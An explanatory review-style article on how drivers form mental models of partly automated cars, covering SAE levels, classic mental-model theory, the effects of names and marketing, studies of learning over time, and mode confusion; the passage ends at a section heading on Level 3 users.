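# Mental Models of Automation and Human Oversight of Autonomous Vehicles

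## Supervised driving automation and what a mental model is

Many cars on sale today can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, but the driver must supervise them by watching the road and stepping in when the automation does not drive safely. How well a driver supervises depends partly on their mental model, the internal picture of the system that they use to explain what the car is doing and predict what it will do next. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea in studies of reasoning, industrial plants and pocket calculators, well before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

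On an ordinary drive, a car travels along a motorway at 110 km/h, automatically holding its lane and its distance from the car in front. The car in front changes lanes, revealing a van standing still 150 metres ahead. At that speed the car covers about 30 metres a second, and hard braking on a dry surface takes roughly 70 metres, so the driver has less than three seconds to notice the van, judge whether the automation will brake, and get a foot to the pedal. The driver does not have time to wait and see what the car does, and can only predict it from what he or she already believes about the system.

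### Who steers, who watches and who steps in

SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines the six levels usually used to classify these systems. The levels differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who acts as the fallback, bringing the car to safety when the automation cannot continue.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
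|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | User, when asked |
| 4, high automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

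Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, is a Level 1 feature. The car in the example operates at Level 2. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) classifies Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4 and treats Level 5 as a goal that nobody has reached.

For supervision, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. The two can feel identical to the driver because the car steers and controls its own speed in both, but the driver's duties are very different. At Level 2, the driver must watch the whole time. At Level 3, according to *From Concept to Action* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2024), the user may read or send messages but must return to driving at once when the system issues a takeover request. A car may offer Level 3 on some stretches of road and only Level 2, or no automation, on others, so the driver's duties can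 change several times in a single trip. Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which mode is active, and therefore about what they must do.

A level describes how driving is divided between the car and the driver, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may go hundreds of kilometres without an error, but it remains Level 2 because its maker leaves the driver to monitor the road. Specialists have also had some trouble with the boundaries between levels. The main changes in SAE International's 2021 revision included clearer language on where Level 3 ends and Level 4 begins (*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). Criticism has continued since then, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews it.

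Each system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it was designed. A domain might be limited to divided motorways with visible lane markings, or it might exclude heavy rain. Pai Mangalore (2022) notes that drivers may have to intervene because these domains are limited, and so need to know the limits. A Level 3 system must detect that it is reaching a limit and ask for help, but a Level 2 driver cannot count on such a request. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, point out that many limits come from the road and can appear suddenly, as when lane markings vanish. Drivers may also have to intervene inside the domain. The stopped van may be on the kind of road the system was designed for, in clear weather, and the driver must still make sure that the car stops.

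The car in the example may also have automatic emergency braking, a crash-avoidance feature separate from the system that maintains its lane position and following distance. SAE International allows for such features in cars at every level, but counts crash avoidance as a function of the driving automation only from Level 3 upwards. A Level 2 driver approaching the van may therefore be relying on two mechanisms with different limits while thinking of them as one thing, "the car".

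### From Craik's small-scale model to the user's model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its first clear form in *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), which proposed that thought works by imitating events. A person translates something in the world into symbols, works on the symbols to reach other symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the way tides do. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality can try out several actions and pick the best before the situation arrives. An engineer can test a bridge in thought without sending a train over it, and the driver behind the van can predict what would happen if the car were left to handle the situation, without trying it.

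Craik also recognized that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. Nothing in the model itself indicates where this will happen.

Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) recount in *Reasoning about possibilities* that the theory began independently of Craik, as an account of how people understand what they hear and read: they construct models of the situations described and draw the conclusions that hold in all of those models. The theory predicted some errors that people make with great confidence. In one problem, either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Jane is kneeling by the fire. Is she looking at the television? Most people answer yes, but this does not follow, because the statement about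 Mark could be the true one, and the statement about Jane could then be false even though she is kneeling. According to the theory, people make this error because a quick, intuitive model represents what is true in each possibility and leaves out what is false. The experiments used verbal puzzles and do not support a theory of braking, but they show that a person can reason sensibly from an incomplete model and feel no doubt about the result.

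In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman moved the discussion from puzzles to machines. He watched experienced users do sums on pocket calculators while thinking aloud, and found that their understanding was still patchy. They mixed up the features of different calculators. They pressed the clear key several times in case one press had not registered, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One woman refused to use the memory because she was afraid of wiping it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that a model need not be technically accurate so long as it works. His calculator users coped with their doubts by being careful, which took a few extra key presses. A driver who is unsure about the van can also be careful and brake early, so the greater concern is a driver who is confident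 but wrong.

Norman's *Cognitive Engineering*, published three years later, explains why users end up with a different picture of a system from the designer's. It separates three things that people tend to confuse: the designer's conception of the system (the Design Model), the user's conception (the User's Model), and the System Image, which is everything the user meets, including controls, displays, manuals and messages. Users never have access to the Design Model, so they have to build their own model from the System Image alone. Norman added that people do not always read the documentation, so the device itself has to convey most of the information. In a car, the engineers may know precisely which stationary objects the software filters out, while the driver knows only a steering-wheel icon, a product name, and how the car behaved last week.

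Rouse and Morris (1985) give the most widely useful definition for this subject in *On Looking into the Black Box*, which compares how control engineers and cognitive scientists used the term. They define mental models by their function, which is to let a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. For the driver behind the van, prediction matters most, but it depends on being able to describe and explain the system. A driver who understands that the system follows moving vehicles has a reason to expect trouble with a parked one.

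If a mental model is simply whatever a person knows about a system, research will conclude only that people have to know things to do their jobs. Rouse and Morris admitted that their own definition did not fully avoid this problem, and they wrote of "the possibly marginal value of the construct". They also warned against assuming a model, adjusting its parameters until it reproduces how people perform, and then concluding that people have that model in their heads. A good fit shows that the assumed model predicts performance, but not that anyone thinks that way.

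### A general model and an applied one

In 2020, Seppelt and Victor distinguished between knowing how vehicle automation works and using that knowledge at the right moment, and Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth explain how the two connect. The general model is what a driver has learned, from instruction and use, about the system's goals, processes and limits. It guides attention, so a driver who believes the system handles stationary vehicles poorly will look for them. What the driver then perceives activates the applied model, an understanding of the current situation that shows in behaviour. The two models can differ, as when a driver correctly says in a questionnaire at home that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle, but expects it to stop for a particular van on the motorway.

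The distinction is plausible, but in 2024 it still needed testing. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth found that researchers had mostly questioned drivers before and after a drive, and had not compared the answers with the applied model and driving performance. They plan a simulator study to make these comparisons, but their paper contains no results. Researchers are also still working on the basic concept. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) offer another conceptual model of what drivers hold in mind.

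Put together, these accounts give a fairly concrete list of what a Level 2 driver's model has to contain. For the van:

- The system's purpose. It is there to hold a lane and a gap, and not to take over the whole job of driving.
- Its limits, including the conditions outside its operational design domain and the objects to which it may not respond inside it.
- Its current state. Is it still controlling both steering and speed, or did it switch off a moment ago?
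- Its next action. Will it brake for the van, how hard, and how soon would that braking begin?
- The driver's own duty, which here is to watch and to brake if the car does not.

The first four follow from Rouse and Morris. The last matters more in a car than in the plants and cockpits studied in the older literature, because the driver's duty changes with the level of automation. A driver can correctly understand everything the machine does and still wrongly believe that it is supposed to watch for stopped vehicles. Merat and Louw similarly ask designers to ensure that users understand their responsibility at every stage of the task.

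### Trust, situation awareness and attention

Three related ideas appear in almost every study of automated driving, often in the same sentence as mental models. Each can vary independently of the driver's mental model of the system.

Trust concerns how far a driver is willing to depend on the system. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, found definitions ranging from an attitude or expectation to an intention. A driver with little idea of how the car detects obstacles may trust it completely, as people trust lifts. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the current situation. Overreliance means depending on the system for something it cannot reliably do. Changing a driver's mental model may or may not change their trust. Some drivers will read a warning about stopped vehicles, believe it, and still depend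 on the car because it has always stopped so far.

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant things around the car at a given moment, understanding them, and projecting what comes next. If a lorry hides a van until the last moment, the driver may have an excellent mental model of the automation but poor situation awareness, because he or she does not yet know there is anything to brake for.

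Attention is narrower still. A driver can have both eyes on the van and not brake, because he or she expects the car to do it. This difference between what the driver predicts and what the system does is an expectation mismatch, and looking at the road does not remove it. The reverse also happens, when a driver knows what the car will do but is not looking at the road. In a simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, the automation failed without warning on two drives. While the car drove, participants only had to read words on road signs on one drive, but on the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure on the drive with the search task, they left their lane more often, took longer to regain control, and moved their eyes more erratically. Merat and Louw take this as an illustration of the harm from unclear responsibility. They may be right,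 but the extra task also drew people's eyes off the road, so the result does not show whether the cause was a mistaken belief about who was in charge or a simple lack of visual information.

That difficulty runs through the whole field, and Heikoop and colleagues complained about it. They took fifteen psychological terms, ran 315 searches pairing them with phrases for automated driving, and narrowed the results to 43 articles that stated a link between at least two of the terms. The articles used the terms inconsistently. Mental workload appeared as driver workload, cognitive load, overload and underload. "Complacency" sometimes meant reliance and sometimes misplaced trust. Mental models were described as a "conceptual model", a "mental representation" or knowledge of how something behaves. Researchers call this problem construct proliferation. It happens when researchers coin a new name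 for something that already has one, then treat a correlation between the two names as a discovery.

Heikoop and colleagues used those 43 articles to draw a diagram linking nine terms, in which a developing mental model can recalibrate trust over time. The arrows record what authors have written, including claims they repeated from one another, and no experiment had tested the diagram. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledged that consensus does not make a claim true, and that researchers may favour some terms because others already use them or because a questionnaire can measure them easily.

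The criticism also applies to the account of mental models given above. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth say that situation awareness represents the applied model, and they plan to measure the applied model by measuring situation awareness. If so, the two terms mean nearly the same thing. The criticism applies less to the general model, because a driver carries it from trip to trip and a researcher can ask about it outside any particular traffic situation. The separate terms are worth keeping where the remedies differ. Better instruction might correct a false belief about stopped vehicles, but it will not help a driver who could not see past a lorry.

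### Bainbridge's irony

Even a driver with a good mental model has to maintain it, and good automation can make that harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed. She argued that this removes the easy parts of the operator's work and makes the hard parts harder.

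Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy when taking over, just when something is already wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people build and retain it by acting and seeing what happens. Some plant operators came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

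These problems get worse as automation improves. Operators stay alert, practised and suspicious when a system fails every ten minutes, but when it fails once a year they get almost no practice and have very little reason to look. This is why Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

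It is debatable how much of this applies to cars. A driver watches a moving road rather than a steady dial, so the half-hour figure should not be applied directly to motorway driving. Most drivers also still drive by hand for part of many trips, which should slow the loss of basic skill. This practice may help with supervision too, as suggested by a Kessel and Wickens experiment that Rouse and Morris describe. People who had first controlled a system by hand were later better at monitoring it than people who had trained only by monitoring. In other respects, drivers are worse off than pilots. Pilots are professionals who follow set procedures, as Heikoop and colleagues observe, while drivers usually have only basic training. Drivers also have far less time to respond, less than three seconds in the case of the van. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable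 automatic response rather than a human takeover. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Where people do have to take over, she advised regular practice, either through a period of manual control in each shift or in a simulator. Private motorists don't work shifts or have simulators. They can maintain their steering and braking skills by switching the system off, but this gives them no practice in noticing when the car is about to do the wrong thing.

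## Where drivers' expectations come from and how experience changes them

Without such practice, drivers form their expectations of the system from its name, advertisements, other people's stories, a few minutes with a salesperson, perhaps the manual, and then how the car behaves on the road. Early impressions affect what a driver notices later. Experience corrects some mistaken beliefs within a few hours but not others, and a mistaken belief about how the system handles stopped vehicles can easily persist.

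### Names, advertising and hearsay

A driver may know a system's name years before sitting in the car. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, run in 2018 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, to find out how a name alone affects what drivers think is safe. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 names, picked at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura shared. Without giving the car brand or describing the system, they asked which activities would be safe while it was running. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot,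 compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, and 3% with the others. Autopilot had the highest figure for every activity, while the other four names differed much less from one another.

Super Cruise, which used a camera to monitor the driver's gaze, was the only one of the five systems that did not check for hands on the wheel. So the people most inclined to let go of the wheel were thinking of a system that required them to hold it.

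Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. That is a fair objection to applying the 48% to Autopilot users, since few respondents had driven a car with any Level 2 system. But the survey does measure what people believe before they learn more about these systems, and future owners start with those beliefs too. *What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring association AAA, is harder to interpret. It reports that 40% of Americans expect that systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist can drive the car by themselves. AAA attributes this to the names, but without a more modest name for comparison, the figure could also reflect advertising, news coverage or general optimism about technology.

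In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) went beyond asking about a name by telephone and ran an experiment with 90 drivers who had never driven a Level 2 car. All of them were given the same vehicle, a Cadillac with Super Cruise and its logos covered. One group learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its capabilities and how much work it saved. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the one in the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with both hands behind the head. Both versions contained the important safety information, and neither contained anything false.

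Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight scenarios on the questionnaire, which included a slow motorcycle ahead and a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone to their ear while using the system. Yet 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that the driver must watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at any time. The branding changed what people believed about the car's abilities but had little effect on their understanding of their own duty. Because the name, pictures and tone of voice all changed together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effects of the other two.

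The label given to an AI system does not always change how people judge it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), 478 online participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, and the choice of word did not significantly affect how they judged specific driving scenarios. But both words are positive, and the contrast between them is much weaker than the contrast between assisting a driver and replacing one.

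Beliefs that people express on a questionnaire may also have little effect on their driving. The best evidence on this question is a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness summarize. Participants read an introduction that either raised or lowered their trust in a Level 3 system. Those who read the version that raised trust looked away from the road for longer, were less likely to intervene when the automation did something possibly unsafe, and were slower to respond and more likely to crash when the system handed back control in an emergency.

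Drivers get some of their beliefs from news stories, social media and friends rather than from manufacturers. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, quotes a participant who looked forward to trying a system in the city because "I've read about it", even though the system was a prototype that existed only for that study.

### The handover and the manual

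Buying a car is a natural time to correct such ideas, but many buyers get little help. *Stepping over the Threshold* (Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which almost a quarter of drivers had received no information about the assistance systems they had bought. Of those who had received some, only 9% had a chance to try the systems out. Singer and Jenness also describe a Boston-area study in which researchers questioned salespeople for six brands, and many gave inadequate or inaccurate explanations of safety-critical systems.

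A live demonstration does not always prepare drivers better than a booklet or video. Some of Singer and Jenness's participants sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a motorway, while others read the booklet or watched a video. The demonstration group rated their introduction as more useful, but when they drove, they kept their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals more than the others. They were also the least likely to respond promptly when, near the end of the outward leg, the system reached the limit of its mapped road and returned control without advance notice.

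The manual usually lists the system's limits. Novakazi and colleagues cite two surveys, published in 2008 and 2012, which found that most drivers did not know the manufacturers' warnings, that those who did had trouble applying them on the road, and that drivers preferred to learn as they went. Novakazi adds that drivers find the manuals too technical and abstract. Deliberate training can work better than a manual, but most owners start their first drive without any.

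### How earlier beliefs affect what a driver notices

Novakazi offers the most detailed account of how these beliefs influence later learning, based on four studies. The first was an online survey of about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China. The second used seven months of data from 132 cars in Gothenburg, with 12 follow-up interviews. The other two were road studies, with 20 and 16 novice users, in which a hidden person drove a car that participants experienced as automated.

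In this account, a driver's mental model consists of beliefs about when they can use the system, what the vehicle does, and what they should do themselves. These beliefs depend on one another, so a driver who believes they are allowed to let go of the wheel will also expect the car to handle more.

Six factors then affect what the driver perceives on the road. Four are already in the driver's head: preconceptions, previous experience, trust, and a sense of how safe the system is. Novakazi calls these "perceptual sets", the psychologist Floyd Allport's term for a readiness to perceive things in a certain way. The other two, the car's movement and the signals from its displays, sounds and vibrations, reach the driver through the senses. The driver combines all this, compares the result with the existing mental model, and either keeps the model or revises it. If nothing surprising happens, the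 driver takes the drive as confirmation of the model.

Novakazi illustrates the danger with an imaginary system that keeps its distance from moving vehicles but does not respond to stationary ones, a limit that often appears only in the manual. A driver who doesn't know this may assume that the car will stop at a red light. Ordinary traffic could strengthen the belief, because the system slows down when the car ahead stops for a light. A driver who already thinks the car can read traffic lights will take this as a response to the light, while a driver with a better model would understand that the system is following the car ahead.

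The evidence for the six factors is thinner than the list of studies suggests. All six came from three studies that involved interviews with 48 people in total, 12 of whom worked for Volvo Cars. The large survey contributed to Novakazi's account of the conditions in which people use the systems. Interviews are a good way to discover what might matter, but to establish that a preconception changed what somebody noticed, a researcher has to give people that preconception first.

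### The first drives

In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. The realistic description included the situations the system could not handle, the idealized description left them out, and the wrong description added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports the experiment in detail.

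The groups' understanding of the system started far apart and converged on that of the realistic group, but their trust and acceptance did not converge. In the realistic group, both grew steadily from drive to drive. In the group that had read about non-existent problems, they started lower but followed the same upward trend. In the idealized group, they fell steadily and did not recover, although these drivers used the same system and ended up with a fairly accurate idea of it. The failures themselves can't explain the decline, since the realistic group met the same failures and trusted the system more each time. The difference was that the realistic group had expected the failures and the idealized group had not.

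Beggiato and Krems also tested whether drivers anticipated trouble. They gave them a visual task during the drive and recorded how often they worked on it, reasoning that a driver who expects a problem will put the task aside. Drivers given the realistic description put it aside as the difficult situations developed. Drivers given the idealized description did so only on later drives, after each kind of problem had surprised them once. The group given the wrong description had stopped expecting the invented problems by the second drive and was less prepared for the corresponding situations.

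These results are encouraging about how well drivers learn from experience, but the simulator offered unusually good conditions for learning, because every driver met the omitted problems three times at no risk. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up on a real road. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, rising steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so that going from one drive to two brought the same proportional change as going from five to ten. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours. It is hard to know how far this figure applies elsewhere, because drivers who repeat one route soon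 run out of new situations.

The drivers also tended to forget limits that they had read about but never encountered. The warnings they forgot on the road were true, unlike those forgotten in the simulator. Until a problem occurs, a driver can't tell a warning about a rare problem from a warning about an imaginary one.

Singer and Jenness found that even one drive can move beliefs in the wrong direction. Their participants used the system for about 35 minutes and 50 km on a divided highway in Maryland, then answered the same questions again. In each of the 18 scenarios about speed and steering where a group's answers changed significantly, the group became more confident. Among participants who had read the cautious booklet about DriveAssist, the share who wrongly thought that the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. The AutonoDrive group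 became more confident that the system could cope with heavy snow, though they drove between August and October and cannot have learned this from driving in snow. They had watched the car do well in easy conditions and assumed it would also do well in hard ones.

### Months of ownership

Owners drive on more varied roads, and for longer, than any experiment provides. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 people in Iowa who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and analysed the 37 who completed six months. Participants took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenarios. Of these 23 items, 8 were about what the system does and 15 were about its limits. Participants also rated how sure they were of their true-or-false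 answers.

Buyers already knew what the system did, scoring 89.5% on those questions at the start and 87.8% half a year later. Their scores on its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%. Someone who guessed on the true-or-false items and had no idea about the scenarios would get about 40%. The overall score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, but this increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and could be due to chance. Owners' confidence in their knowledge increased more, from 70.6% to 84.1% (p < 0.001).

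The averages conceal large differences between people. Carney and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their final score and final confidence.

| Group | Drivers | Final score | Final confidence | Change in score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 90.5% | 93.6% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| Strong and unconfident | 8 | 87.5% | 75.0% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
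| Weak and confident | 12 | 67.0% | 89.8% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 51.6% | 71.1% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

The largest group, 12 of the 37 drivers, is worrying because its members knew slightly less than when they bought the car but had become much more confident. The changes in score may partly reflect chance, because the researchers formed the groups from the final results. Drivers who happened to do well on the last test were more likely to end up in a strong group and to look like good learners, and the reverse is true of the weak groups. Final scores and final confidence are still enough to show that some drivers knew little but were confident.

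*Longer-term exposure vs training*, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, found that after six months of use, these owners still knew less about the system than people in an earlier study who had received a short but extensive introduction to it.

Time in the car may be a poor measure of experience. In the Gothenburg fleet, Novakazi and colleagues found that drivers' views changed when particular situations contradicted their expectations, not simply as the months went by. Ten of the 132 drivers activated the assistance systems no more than four times in seven months, which gave them little opportunity to encounter such situations. One interviewee had hoped for more than the system delivered and had decided not to use it. A driver who gives up early avoids the risks of overreliance but will still be inexperienced with these systems in the next car.

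Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, tested the effect of unusual situations more directly, with four simulator sessions about a week apart. Drivers' understanding of the system improved with practice. Drivers who met rare situations at the edge of the system's abilities understood it better than those who met only routine traffic, according to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*. The study had only 16 drivers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction fits what Beggiato and Krems found ten years earlier.

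### Why a limit the driver never meets goes unlearned

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

Suppose that a driver wants to estimate the probability that the car will respond correctly to a vehicle ahead. At first the driver has no idea, and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the car then handles s out of n encounters, Bayes' rule gives an estimate for the next encounter of

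(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Over several months, the car handles 1,000 encounters with moving vehicles and meets no stationary ones. A driver who counts them all as "vehicles ahead" estimates the chance that the car will handle the next one at (1,000 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. When the stationary van appears, that driver expects the car to brake. Another driver, with the same car and the same history, counts stationary vehicles separately. With none counted so far, the estimate for the van is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, the same as on the day of purchase, so this driver has good reason to brake.

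Both drivers have done the arithmetic correctly. They differ only in which encounters they group together, and the 1,000 encounters contain no information about which grouping is right. Based on the car's behaviour so far, a driver has no more reason to separate stopped vehicles from moving ones than red cars from blue ones. The reason to separate them lies in how the sensors and software work, which a driver has to learn from someone else.

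Even a direct encounter may not correct a driver's expectations. Suppose the car fails to respond to one stationary vehicle and the driver brakes in time. The driver who keeps a separate estimate for stationary vehicles now puts the car's chance of responding at (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%. The driver who pools all experience goes from 1001/1002 to 1001/1003, which is still 99.8%, and may put the incident down to bad luck. A frightening experience would probably change a real person's estimate more than the formula does. But many drivers will never have that experience because they brake early whenever they are unsure, which is safe but keeps them from finding out what the car would have done.

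The formula also does not account for forgetting. Someone who has read the manual might start with an estimate of 10% for stationary vehicles, and under the formula, 1,000 encounters with moving traffic would not change it. In Beggiato and colleagues' road study, however, drivers tended to forget warnings that their experience never confirmed. One possible explanation is that the separate estimate gradually merges with the general one, but the study was not designed to establish the mechanism. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time.

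### Equations for when drivers rely on the system

Other researchers have tried to predict from moment to moment whether a driver will use the automation. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, describe the driver by three quantities that change every second: trust in the automation (T), perceived risk of an accident (R) and mental workload (W), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth quantity, d, stands for the difficulty of the road, and is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. If k is the current second, then

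T(k+1) = a_T · T(k) + b_T · d(k) + c_T

R(k+1) = a_R · R(k) + b_R · d(k) + c_R

W(k+1) = a_W · W(k) + b_W · d(k) + c_W

Trust a second from now equals a fraction (a) of present trust, plus an effect of the road, plus a constant (c). When a is close to 1, trust changes slowly. The number b gives the effect of a construction zone, which on average lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. The constant c produces a gradual drift.

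The model is a "hybrid" because it combines these smooth changes with an abrupt one. Reliance, q, is 1 when the automation is on and 0 when it is off:

q(k+1) = 1 if T(k+1) > θ_T, or R(k+1) < θ_R, or W(k+1) > θ_W; otherwise q(k+1) = 0

Each θ is a personal threshold. A driver uses the automation if trust is high enough, the risk seems low enough, or the workload is so high that help is welcome. Any one of these is enough, so a very busy driver may leave the system on without trusting it. Each person has 12 parameters, three for each of the three states plus the three thresholds.

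With invented values, suppose that a_T = 0.98, b_T = −0.01 and c_T = 0.016, and that a driver with a trust threshold of 0.7 enters a construction zone with trust at 0.8. Trust then falls towards 0.3 and drops below the threshold after 12 seconds. In the model, the driver switches the automation off at that point unless the risk seems low or the workload is high.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people aged 19 to 31, each of whom made one continuous drive through a simulated city and rated their trust, risk and workload at junctions. For 13 of the 16, the fitted model gave the correct on-or-off state more than 80% of the time. Part of that success was easy to achieve, because two of the 13 never switched and a constant prediction scored 100% for them. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half, using only the seven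 people whose data it had described best. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four of them and was 41%, 67% and 36% for the others. For one driver, the model correctly predicted all three takeovers from about five minutes of earlier data, so the approach may be useful for some individuals, but the sample is too small to say for how many.

The model omits a good deal that matters for supervision. It doesn't include drivers' beliefs about what the car can do, so a stopped van and a moving van would enter the equations in the same way unless somebody coded one as a more difficult road. It also doesn't represent learning from the car's behaviour. The trust equation is the same whether the automation is on or off, and the automation in the experiment never made a mistake, so no driver had a failure to learn from. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax the first of these restrictions and to add distraction.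 At present, q = 1 covers both a driver who is watching the road closely and one who is looking at a phone.

An older simulator study suggests that the missing beliefs matter. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested how 26 people, some of them regular users of adaptive cruise control, reacted when the system failed. The users' mental model of the system influenced their reactions, but their trust in it did not.

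## Confusion about which driving mode is active

Jeevanandam and Jain's equations treat the automation as either on or off and assume that the driver always knows which. Many cars have several modes, with different duties for the driver, and can switch between them without any action by the driver. A driver who misses a switch keeps behaving as if the old mode were active, and may still be reading messages in a car that now needs supervision.

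### From cockpits to cars

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same action. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) recounts that some early research on mode confusion concerned text editors, in which one key could have several functions depending on the mode. A user who lost track of the mode might spoil a line of text.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), a paper about airline pilots, Nadine Sarter and David Woods pointed out that cockpit automation can change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew selected earlier. A person using a text editor makes a mistake by pressing the wrong key for the current mode, but pilots can also make one by doing nothing, because they have not noticed a change that they did not make. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi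 and colleagues (2024) credit Sarter and Woods with the idea that mode awareness means knowing which automation is active, how it is performing, and what one's own tasks are.

Similar errors occur in cars. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites a finding that up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) describes two later road studies. Wilson and colleagues found that some drivers of a Level 2 car thought the automation was on when it was off. Banks and colleagues found that drivers failed to switch functions on and misunderstood how the system worked, even though the display gave them the information.

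Drivers get confused partly because the rules for changing modes are not obvious. Suppose a Level 2 system is controlling the steering and speed, and the driver turns the wheel to override it. In an online survey of 838 people by Kim and colleagues, 46% answered that the driver would then control the speed too. But according to the manuals of all nine brands the researchers checked, the car continues to control the speed. A driver who gets this wrong may steer around something and then feel the car accelerate.

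People did better on the question about the brake pedal. About 85% expected that after braking they would have to control the distance to the vehicle ahead themselves, which is true in all nine brands. The roughly 15% who got this wrong are a greater worry than the people who got the steering question wrong, because if a driver taps the brake and then waits for the car to keep its distance, neither of them is controlling the gap.

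Five of the nine brands switch off automatic steering when the driver turns the wheel and four do not, so a driver who has learned one car's rules can be wrong about a hire car from another brand. The survey measured what people expected, not how they drove, and only 229 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, so it is better evidence of what people would assume on a first drive than of what experienced users believe.

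### What a Level 3 user has to do

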